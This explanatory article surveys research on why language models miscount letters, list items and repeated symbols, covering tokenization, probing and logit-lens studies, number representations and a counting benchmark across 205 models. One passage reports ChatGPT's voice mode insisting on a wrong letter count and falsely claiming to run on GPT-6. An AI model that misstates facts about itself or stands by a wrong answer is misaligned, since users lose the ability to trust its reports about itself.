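Theorems about what transformers cannot do usually show that they must fail at some length, without giving that length. Yehudai and colleagues' bound for multi-layer transformers is an exception because it is an explicit formula. For a transformer with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, and with K₁, K₂ and R set to 1, the term subtracted from N/2 is about 5 × 10⁵⁰. The formula therefore guarantees an error only for texts longer than about 10⁵¹ tokens. A model could fail at 100 tokens or at a million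 without contradicting the formula.

Huang and colleagues prove that their learner succeeds once the training inputs are long enough, but leave open how long that is. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can take a limit on the size of a C-RASP program and return a training length that is always sufficient. This is true even if the programs count only things that depend on simple counts, as the one for aⁿbⁿ does. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do.

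*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree on all longer ones too. But Yang and colleagues show that in the worst case this length grows exponentially with the size of the program. If it doubled with each added symbol, a program of 100 symbols could need training strings of about 10³⁰ tokens. Particular tasks can be much easier, so a transformer may succeed after training on far shorter inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

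These guarantees also assume that the learner has access to every input up to the training length and fits them all perfectly. A deployed language model learned from a sample of text that was not chosen to teach counting, and its tokens may not match the items to be counted. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers trained to tell whether a list has more ones than zeros remained accurate on lists eight times as long as the longest in training. The five large language models they tested can perform far harder tasks, but all failed at this one by length 128 when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

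## Letters in a word

Small transformers can learn to count rows of 50 items, yet much larger language models have often answered that "strawberry", a ten-letter word with three r's, has two r's. One difference is that a language model doesn't receive the letters as separate items.

### From strawberry to seventeen

In June 2024, users of OpenAI's developer forum reported in the thread *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"* that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o made this mistake. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) credits the problem to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By late August, readers of the linguistics blog Language Log were discussing it under the post *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), and one of them had got the right answer from ChatGPT.

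Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in "strawberry". On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count all three, but according to TechRadar (2026), users soon found that it failed on "cranberry". 9to5Google reported that ChatGPT repeatedly found only one of the three r's in that word.

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video that went viral in September 2026, in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly, with four e's, but insisted that there were three. It also told the user that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee later explained that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could have passed the question to a stronger model but didn't. The video is therefore not evidence about GPT-6.

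Anecdotes like these can't show how often models fail. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on many strings of 4 to 10 characters, allowing only a number as the answer. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, and the seven models averaged 77%. So even when the strawberry question became famous, the models usually got such questions right. But in *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang report that letter counting remains a problem for models with much stronger reasoning, and argue that the same weakness matters in practical tasks such as reading maps made of text characters.

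### What a model receives instead of letters

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry" (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*). Each token has an identification number, which the network uses to look up a list of numbers called an embedding. This process doesn't give the network the token's spelling. To count the r's in "strawberry", the network must have learned that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, and it must add these numbers.

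A language model has to learn the spelling of many tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways "strawberry" can appear, with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them.

Models learn little about spelling from ordinary text, because people rarely write down which letters a word contains. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied how this knowledge develops by training small transformers on tasks such as removing a letter from a sentence or reversing the sentence. The ability appeared suddenly and late in training, and larger vocabularies delayed it further. With a vocabulary of about 8,000 four-letter tokens, a model with 10 million weights had not acquired it after 750,000 training steps, while one with 150 million weights needed 81,000.

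Cosma and colleagues call tokenization the root of the strawberry problem, though none of their tasks involves counting. Their results suggest that a large enough model can eventually learn the spellings. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that language models can spell tokens very accurately, even though their embeddings do not fully encode the letters. The models reconstruct the spelling in their middle and upper layers.

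According to Dataconomy, the model answers "two" because it counts the tokens that contain an r, and "berry" counts only once. If so, a model should do much worse when both copies of a repeated letter are in the same token than when they are in different tokens.

### Giving each letter its own token

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) changed the tokens while keeping the letters the same. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's in four formats. In a plain string, such as "abbab", the tokenizer groups two to four letters into a token. When spaces or commas separate the letters, a letter often shares its token with the separator. Using both commas and quotation marks gives each letter its own token. The table shows how often the model gave the correct number of a's, with and without instructions to write a running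 count.

| Format | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model wrote a running count, separating the letters more than doubled its accuracy on the shorter strings. Without the running count, separating them helped much less, and hardly at all on the longer strings. A running count alone did not help on long plain strings, where accuracy was about the same as guessing. The model therefore needed both separate letters and a running count. Its wrong answers on the long plain strings were always too low. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tokens such as "abaa", whose a's the model may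 miss entirely.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, kept a running count, its accuracy on 30 to 40 letters also rose, from 50.6% for plain strings to 91.4% with commas. Quotation marks lowered it to 87.3%, perhaps because they made the written steps longer.

Tokenization clearly matters in these tests, but they may exaggerate its effect on real words. Uzan and Pinter object that adding separators makes the input longer and unlike the text that models learned from. Some differences in accuracy between letters also remain when every letter has its own token. In strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn equally from z, b, r and e, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e 51.9% of the time.

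### Finding letters and adding them up

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count each letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best, with at least one mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the models made mistakes in more than half. The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word, and were usually right about letters that occurred once. They made far more errors on letters that occurred two or three times, usually by counting too few.

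This study also tested the prediction that follows from Dataconomy's explanation. For letters that occurred exactly twice, the error rate was similar whether they were in the same token or different ones. Across all words, errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is counting rather than tokenization. In CharBench, too, GPT-4o's accuracy was unrelated to the number of tokens but fell as the true count rose. Tokens mattered more when a model had to locate a letter in a word, which was harder when the token containing the letter was longer.

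These results rule out the idea that models simply count tokens, but they do not rule out tokenization as a cause of the errors. A word's letters are just as hidden in one token as in three, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much the model knows about them. A model that could only detect whether a letter was present, and answered "one" whenever it was, would also be right about letters that appear once and undercount repeated ones.

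Rabe and colleagues tested the role of spelling more directly. They trained two models with about 800 million weights each, identical except that one had spelling built into its embeddings. Adding spelling raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, which still left almost three out of four answers wrong.

### A correct count that loses to a habit

Even a model that has information about repeated letters may not use it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The base models did little better. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "one", while Llama spread its answers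 almost evenly among the three. Versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%.

Yet in most layers, probes could read the correct count from the models' internal states at the end of the word more than 80% of the time, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The test words were not in the probes' training data, so the probes had not just memorized them. The probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

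Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find which layers favoured a wrong answer over the correct count. This method applies the model's final output step to the internal state at an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In the smaller Qwen model, the last two layers increased the wrong answer's lead over the correct one by about 21 percentage points. In the smaller Llama model, the last feed-forward layer alone increased it by about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues describe these layers as suppressing the correct answer in favour of a simple rule, such as always answering "one". *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that late layers similarly overwrite the correct answer when models count whole words.

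There is strong evidence that the information is present in the models, but this does not establish that they have already worked out the answer. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probes, unlike the model, did not have to identify which letter the question was about. They also applied the logit lens only to prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer was bound to become the top prediction at some layer. The more informative result is how much its score rose at the very end of the network. It is unknown whether much larger models fail in the same way.

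### Why 30 is easier than 29

The habit of answering "one" is an extreme case of a more general tendency to favor common numbers. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted lists of 1 to 100 letters or words. In the most striking result, reported in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters correctly 97% of the time, but lists of 29 letters only 17% of the time. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

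McCoy and colleagues attribute this to how language models learn. A model trained to predict the next word learns which words are likely in general, as well as which ones fit the current text. Suppose its internal evidence fits 29 and 30 equally well, and 30 is five times as common. The model should then give 30 a probability of five sixths, whichever number is correct. The 97% therefore overstates how well GPT-4 could count to 30, since it also often answered 30 when the correct count was 29.

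Larger numbers tend to be rarer, so the researchers had to separate the effects of size and frequency. They estimated frequency from a billion words of web text. When GPT-4 counted letters, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.76 with its size (ignoring the sign). When it counted words, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.70. The researchers also compared numbers that are unusually common with their immediate neighbours, which kept the average size the same. Both models were much more accurate on the common numbers.

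How common the listed letters or words were had only small and inconsistent effects, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that errors did not depend on how common a word was. The frequency of the answer does matter, and a bias towards common answers could also explain why models undercount repeated letters, since most letters in a word occur once. The bias also appears outside text and in newer models. *RepProbe* (2026) found that video models counting repeated actions also favoured common number words, with 10 making up 13.7% of their answers.

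Written reasoning reduces the influence of common answers but doesn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did better than earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning when the correct answer was improbable. To save money, the researchers left out tasks with many examples, including counting, so the study doesn't show whether o1 closed the gap between 29 and 30.

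### Spelling the word out first

A model that writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" turns three tokens into a list of separate letters that it can read back. It still has to spell the word correctly, but it no longer has to recall how many r's are in "berry". If it also writes a running count after each r, it doesn't have to keep the total in its internal state. The 96.8% in the experiment with quotation marks shows how well this can work when both problems are solved.

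Spelling out a word does not ensure that a model will count its letters correctly. ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and still miscounted the e's. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a model wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, noted one R, and then answered two. In both cases, the model gave a total without marking each letter as it counted.

A model can also miscount because it gets the spelling wrong. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked several models to count the r's in this misspelling, which has four. One of Google's reasoning models left out the extra r when it listed the letters, then numbered the remaining r's correctly and answered three.

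### When everyone knows the answer

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also answered three for the misspelled word. A model that had learned "three" as the answer to a famous question would do the same without counting. Many articles and discussions since 2024 have given the number of r's in "strawberry", and later models may have learned from them. Some users suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer ChatGPT gave in April 2026. The failure on "cranberry" is consistent with that suspicion, but also with a model that had only encountered the strawberry answer many times in training.

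The strawberry question alone can't show whether a model has improved at counting letters. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* found that GPT-4o could now answer it, but when asked to count the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, the model got three of its first ten word-by-word counts wrong and skipped several words. Rabe and colleagues asked their two models the strawberry question too. The ordinary model answered two, and the model with built-in spelling correctly answered three, although it got only 27.4% of the letter counts right in their larger test.

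## Items in a short list, and counts a model holds but does not report

Language models miscount short lists of common words. Tokenization is a much less likely explanation for these errors than for miscounted letters, because words in a list usually remain separate after tokenization, while the letters within a word are hidden. Researchers have therefore looked inside the models to see whether they lack the correct count or hold it but fail to report it.

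### Same lists, different mistakes

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items as a single integer. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained rare words, words in other languages or random strings of letters and digits. On common words, average accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

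Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words, but only 5% of the lists of 11 and 75% of the lists of 12. It nearly always answered 12 when there were 11 items, and it tended to answer 14 when there were 15. Two other models related to Qwen, as well as Gemma 2 27B, also did much worse on odd lengths than on even ones. When Llama 3.1 70B miscounted common words, its answer was too low 99% of the time. OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-range numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. Error patterns can differ within a model family, since Gemma 2 9B did not share Gemma 2 27B's trouble with odd lengths.

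Weber's law and the averaging done by attention both imply that accuracy should fall steadily as lists get longer, so neither explains why a model that fails at 11 items recovers at 12.

More tokens per item did not make counting harder either. In one example, a list of 11 random strings took 49 tokens, while 11 common words took 11. All seven models were still more accurate on random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, perhaps partly because random strings are easier to tell apart. In another test, one item was a two-word name such as "new york". When the number of items was even, Qwen 32B gave the number of items in about 65% to 78% of cases and the number of separate words in at most 12.5%.

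The frequency of number words accounted for many of GPT-4's errors but explains less here. In a sample of 50,000 documents from OLMo's training data, the correlation between how often a number appeared and the model's accuracy on lists of that length was 0.66, but it was −0.12 for lists of eight or more. Qwen 32B favoured even numbers before it was trained to follow instructions, and that training widened the gap between even and odd lengths from 47 to 77 percentage points. Ait Hou and colleagues did not find what in the training data causes these patterns.

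Newer models do much better. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on lists of up to 20 items. The model with 2 billion weights gave the right length 78% of the time, the one with 4 billion 96%, and the one with 9 billion 100%. Each prompt began with three solved examples, which may account for part of the improvement.

The same models had trouble finding an item by its position. In lists of 20, the largest of the three was right 83.9% of the time when positions were counted from the start, but only 16.1% when they were counted from the end (chance was 5%). The researchers suggest that a model labels each item with its running number as it reads. The last label then gives the length directly, while finding the third item from the end requires a subtraction. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language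 and Vision-Language Models*, found similar labels in single tokens, which carried a running count that they could extract and transfer to another context. A person who can count a list can also count back from its end, so the models' perfect totals do not imply that they have a counting procedure they can use for other tasks.

### How to read a count from a model's internal state

To find out whether a model that answers wrongly nevertheless has the right count, Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on 520 lists of common words, 40 of each length. For list *i*, let hᵢ be the model's internal state just before it answers and nᵢ the true number of items. The probe consists of the weights w and the constant b that minimize

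Σ (nᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α|w|²

The last term discourages large weights. Since hᵢ contains thousands of numbers and there are only 520 lists, a probe can fit almost any set of labels, so its accuracy on the training lists means little. The researchers trained each probe on four fifths of the lists, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every list. They rounded the probe's output to the nearest whole number.

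The table compares Qwen 32B's answers with what the probe read from its last layer.

| Items in the list | Model's answer correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 65% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 11 | 5% | 85% |
| 12 | 75% | 75% |
| 13 | 25% | 85% |
| 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 93% |

Across the seven models, the probes gave the true count for 85% to 96% of the lists that the model got wrong. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time, as expected from guessing among 13 lengths. Probes trained to read the model's own answer identified it for only 40% to 76% of the same lists, so the true count was easier to read than the wrong answer the model was about to give.

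However, the probes did not work on lists longer than those they were trained on. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 and got none right. When the researchers left only one length between 11 and 14 out of the training data, the probe was right on that length more than 70% of the time. So the internal state does not change by the same amount in the same direction with each additional item, as it would if the network kept a simple tally.

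Another reason for caution is that a probe could get the right number from the length of the prompt, even if the model had never counted the items. Common words are generally single tokens and the rest of the prompt was always the same, so the prompt's length rose in step with the number of items. The models' success on random strings suggests that they do more than measure length, but the probe results for common words don't establish this.

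### A late change to the answer

If a model holds the correct count internally, something must keep it out of the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) looked for the cause in five small models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The main prompt contained the word "apple" ten times. Two Qwen models counted correctly, while Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest Qwen model answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

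Probes could read the count accurately in all five models. Venkatesh then used the logit lens to see which answer ranked highest at each layer. In the three models that failed, a feed-forward layer 85% to 93% of the way through the network introduced or restored the wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the top answer was 10 before this layer and 14 after it. Venkatesh concludes that the layer overwrites a correct count. Datta and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about counting letters, and *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a related mismatch in models that count objects in images.

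The evidence for Llama-3.2-3B is good. When Venkatesh replaced the layer's output with its average over lists of different words, the model's answers for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples became 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars restored the correct answer for 10 apples.

The case is much weaker for Llama-3.2-1B. Before the suspect layer, the logit lens gave 12 for every tested length from 8 to 15, so the layer usually replaced one wrong answer with another. Removing the layer's output never corrected a wrong answer. Most of these internal analyses used a single prompt per condition. One of the Qwen models that counted ten apples correctly still answered 10 when a banana replaced one of them, as if it were giving the length of the list rather than the number of apples.

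Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether a repair that works in one model would work in another. They reversed and halved the output of a late feed-forward layer. They chose the layer using half of the failures and tested the change on the other half. It corrected 20% of the failures on odd lengths in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In an earlier trial with eight Gemma failures, the rate was about 69% because the researchers chose the best layer using the same examples they tested it on. Even in Qwen 32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

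A model might also give the wrong answer even if no layer overwrites its correct count. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, attributes the failure on single-digit counts to the final step, which converts the internal state into a digit. Ait Hou and colleagues found that in Qwen 32B, this step uses very similar directions for the digits 1 and 2, with a cosine of 0.865 (1 would mean identical), so a small late change can turn 11 into 12. When they supplied the first digit for a list of 11 items, the model gave a probability of 88.5% to 2 and 11.1% to 1 for the second digit.

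These explanations may hold for different models, and the probes alone can't show whether a model would have answered correctly without one faulty part.

### Two codes for written numbers

To state a count, a model must first represent the numbers it might give as the answer. Researchers have found two kinds of structure in these representations, one suited to rough comparison and the other to exact arithmetic.

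In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) gave models sentences containing one of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and measured the distances between the models' internal states. The distance between the states for two numbers a and b depended mainly on |log a − log b|, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. On a purely logarithmic scale, 1 and 2 are about 70 times as far apart as 100 and 101. In Llama-3-8B's best layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for a linear scale.

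One explanation is that small numbers are more common. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77. A network that can't represent every number precisely will make fewer errors overall if it represents the common ones more precisely. Cheyette and colleagues' older explanation of human estimates started from the same idea. But Cacioli did not change the frequencies in training, so the link is still only a correlation.

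*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. The circle of period 10 therefore places 7, 17 and 27 at the same point, so it records only the last digit. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on it, however large they are.

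Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 15, the angles on this circle are 252° and 180°. They add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, and 72° is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. The other circles and the line supply the rest of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the model GPT-J uses this structure. They changed the first number in an addition problem, then replaced the model's internal state with one calculated from the line and circles for the original number. This raised the original answer's score 86% as much as restoring the real internal state did. Similar circles seem to stand for digits in other models. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), circular probes trained on numerals identified held-out numbers perfectly from the best layer of Mistral 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the probes also identified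 up to 68.6% of numbers written as words, such as "twenty-two", without being trained on them.

Training determines whether the circles appear. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a transformer trained to add nine-digit numbers arranged its numerals by last digit clearly enough for a probe to identify the digit 84% of the time. In a transformer trained on three-digit addition, a probe was right 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

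The two codes can coexist. Cacioli found no sign of a periodic pattern beyond what the logarithmic scale explained, but 16 of the 26 numbers tested end in zero, so the test was poorly suited to finding a circular code for the last digit.

The logarithmic scale resembles the approximate number system, but several results are evidence against equating the two. Cacioli asked models to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The answers implied a Weber fraction of 0.20 for Llama, within the human range, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and its answers depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Mistral did no better than guessing when it compared plain numerals, even though its internal states had the same logarithmic pattern. In the Llama layer where the pattern was strongest, altering the state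 along the logarithmic scale had about the same effect as a random change. Altering it in an early layer had a larger effect, but changed the probability of the answer by only 2.8 percentage points on average.

The more basic difference is that a model reading "47" is given the exact number, while the approximate number system estimates the size of an uncounted set. A closer comparison would be a model that has to track a quantity that its input doesn't state.

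### Counting characters to break a line

Text in emails, source code and scanned books often has a maximum line width. To predict where a line ends, a language model has to track how many characters it contains, although tokens vary in length and come without a character count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

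In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" with its space would bring the line to 46, so it fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model handles such a case in four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line. They start from the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
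2. Other heads estimate the line width from the earlier lines.
3. Later heads compare the two to find how much room is left. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end, so together they distinguish cases that one head would confuse, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining.
4. The model compares the remaining room with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

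The model stores the character count as a position along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the internal states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. A curve that bends through six dimensions can keep neighbouring counts clearly apart without needing very large values in the internal state, as a straight line would. The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. An attention head can rotate the curve for the current count until it nearly lines up with the curve for line width, leaving a slight offset, so that the head responds when the line is nearly full.

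Unlike many probing studies, this one showed that the model uses the count the researchers found in its internal state. When they replaced the part of that state that held the count with the average for a different count, the model's prediction about the line break changed. Removing that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. The characters "@@" appear in listings of changes to computer code, where starting a count from them can make sense. Inserting them into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line made the counting heads attend to them and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other pairs had only a moderate effect, though several that are common in code were also disruptive.

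This comes closer to an approximate number system than the scale for written numbers does. The model builds the quantity from its parts, and the features that respond to particular counts cover wider ranges as the count grows, much like number-tuned neurons. Probes estimate the count with a typical error of about five characters. The researchers did not report how this error grew with the count, so it is unclear whether the error follows Weber's law.

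An estimate is often good enough for breaking lines, because a small error matters only when the next word almost exactly fills the remaining space. A question about the length of a list, however, has only one right answer. The model has also had far more practice with line breaks, which occur throughout every wrapped text in its training data. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found that several modern open model families also predict these breaks reliably, while even the largest GPT-2 is weak at it.

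### Writing out the items, or splitting the list

A model can avoid relying on an internal estimate by writing out the items before giving a count. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked models to do this on lists of 10 to 15 items, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B were right 97% to 100% of the time. Without that instruction, even a version of Qwen 32B trained to write out its reasoning was right on only 45% of the common-word lists.

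*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the items are records scattered through a long text. It compared direct answers with answers after written reasoning in 12 models or pairs of related models. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Averaged over 1 to 20 records and texts of up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

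To see why, they examined Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma model. When these models answer directly, the attention heads that find the records attend to many records at once. When the models reason, these heads attend to each record in turn as the model writes it down. The running count also becomes much easier to identify from the model's internal states. With ten records, the researchers averaged Qwen's internal states for each running number and matched new states to the nearest average. This identified the right number for 46% of records in the original text and 98% in the written reasoning.

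The models use this running state to find their place. The researchers took the state from the end of one written item and inserted it at the end of the previous item. If the state tracks progress, the model should then skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When the researchers reinserted the original state instead, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so twice. The final answer also depended on the written list. Qwen's accuracy was 97% when the researchers blanked out its internal states for the original records, but 1% when they blanked out the states for its written reasoning.

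Ordinary training can produce this method. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count up to ten occurrences of chosen letters in a scrambled passage. The one trained on examples that listed each occurrence without numbering it reached 95% accuracy, while the one trained only on the totals levelled off at 21%.

Writing out the items replaces one hard step with many easier ones, but the small chance of error at each step still adds up. Longer texts also make each record harder to find. With reasoning, one Ministral model counted five records correctly 96.7% of the time in texts of 1,000 tokens, but only 70% in texts of 20,000. The method also requires items that the model can tell apart. In Dai and Fan's rows of identical items, written reasoning did not improve the median result.

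Another approach is to split a long list into short parts, count each part separately and add the results. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* because they find that transformers build up a count from layer to layer and lose precision when a large count needs more layers than the network has. The method could help a lot, judging by Ait Hou and colleagues' results, in which Qwen 32B got none of the lists of 15 common words right but all of the lists of three. If it counted five groups of three as accurately as it counts separate lists of three, and added the results correctly, it would get the longer list right almost every time.

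## Rows of identical items put to 205 language models

Writing out the items in a list helps a model count them because it can tell one item from the next. This doesn't work for a row of identical letters, though such rows are among the easiest things for a person to count. Dai and Fan (2026) initially gave such rows to 126 model variants in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. The current version of their study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, covers 205 models. It includes 296 measurements because many of the models can answer with or without written reasoning.

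### The task

The researchers show the model a row such as "a, a, a, a", ask how many times a symbol occurs, and tell it to return only one integer. They start with a single item and ask once at each length until the model is clearly wrong more often than right. They turn off all tools so that no model can run a program to get the answer.

Notes help little with a row of identical items, because the model can't match a note to the item it had reached. If it writes "20" partway along a row of 60 a's, it has to count again to find the 21st.

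### From right and wrong answers to a capacity

The length of the first mistake would be a poor measure of how far a model can count. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead assume that the model has one accuracy, p₁, up to some length and another, p₂, beyond it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. If n is the number of lengths tested, the fit of a cut after the first k lengths is

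ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of correct answers before and after the cut, p₁ is c₁/k, and p₂ is c₂/(n − k). The counting capacity is the length at which ℓ is highest.

Suppose a model answers at every length from 1 to 70. Up to 50 it is wrong only at 31 and 44, and after 50 it is right only at 55 and 60. A cut at 50 gives accuracies of 96% up to the cut and 10% after it, and ℓ is −14.9. A cut at 60 gives 83% and 0%, and ℓ is −27.0, so the same record is nearly 190,000 times less probable than with a cut at 50. The rule excludes a cut at 30, just before the first mistake, because the model is right at exactly half of the remaining lengths. The capacity is therefore 50.

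A model is very unlikely to reach a high capacity by guessing. If it guessed among 20 numbers around the true count, it would have less than one chance in a thousand of appearing to count up to nine.

The fit assumes a single step, so it locates the limit but can't show how abrupt it is. To measure that, the researchers scanned ten models five more times each and pooled the answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% between 205 and 216 items. In the nine models where this drop could be measured, it spanned 9 to 44 items. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop was the most gradual relative to capacity, spanning 43% of its capacity, but even that is far more abrupt than accumulating slips would produce.

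### Capacities from 2 to 627

The median capacity is 50, and capacities range from 2 for Llama-3.2-1B to 627 for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Many of these models can take in a million tokens of text at once (their context window). The table groups the measurements that ended because the model answered wrongly, not because it ran out of output tokens.

| Year of release | Measurements | Median capacity | Median context window (tokens) |
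|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 106 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 124 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

Between 2024 and 2026, the median capacity doubled while the median context window grew almost eightfold.

Newer models in a family do not always count higher. Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 all have capacities between 573 and 627, but Opus 4.7 reaches only about 157, and Opus 5 reaches 179 without reasoning and 132 with it. GPT-5.4 counts to 208 without reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol to 94. The catalogue predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and reversals this large make the older models a poor guide to how those two would do.

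### Wrong by exactly a hundred

In a test run after the first version of the study, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers past its limit, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. When the researchers asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 tests on rows of up to 479 items, though its capacity in that series was 367. So the model was not guessing, although the first version of the study had described what happens past the limit as a collapse into guessing, with 500 as the most frequent wrong answer.

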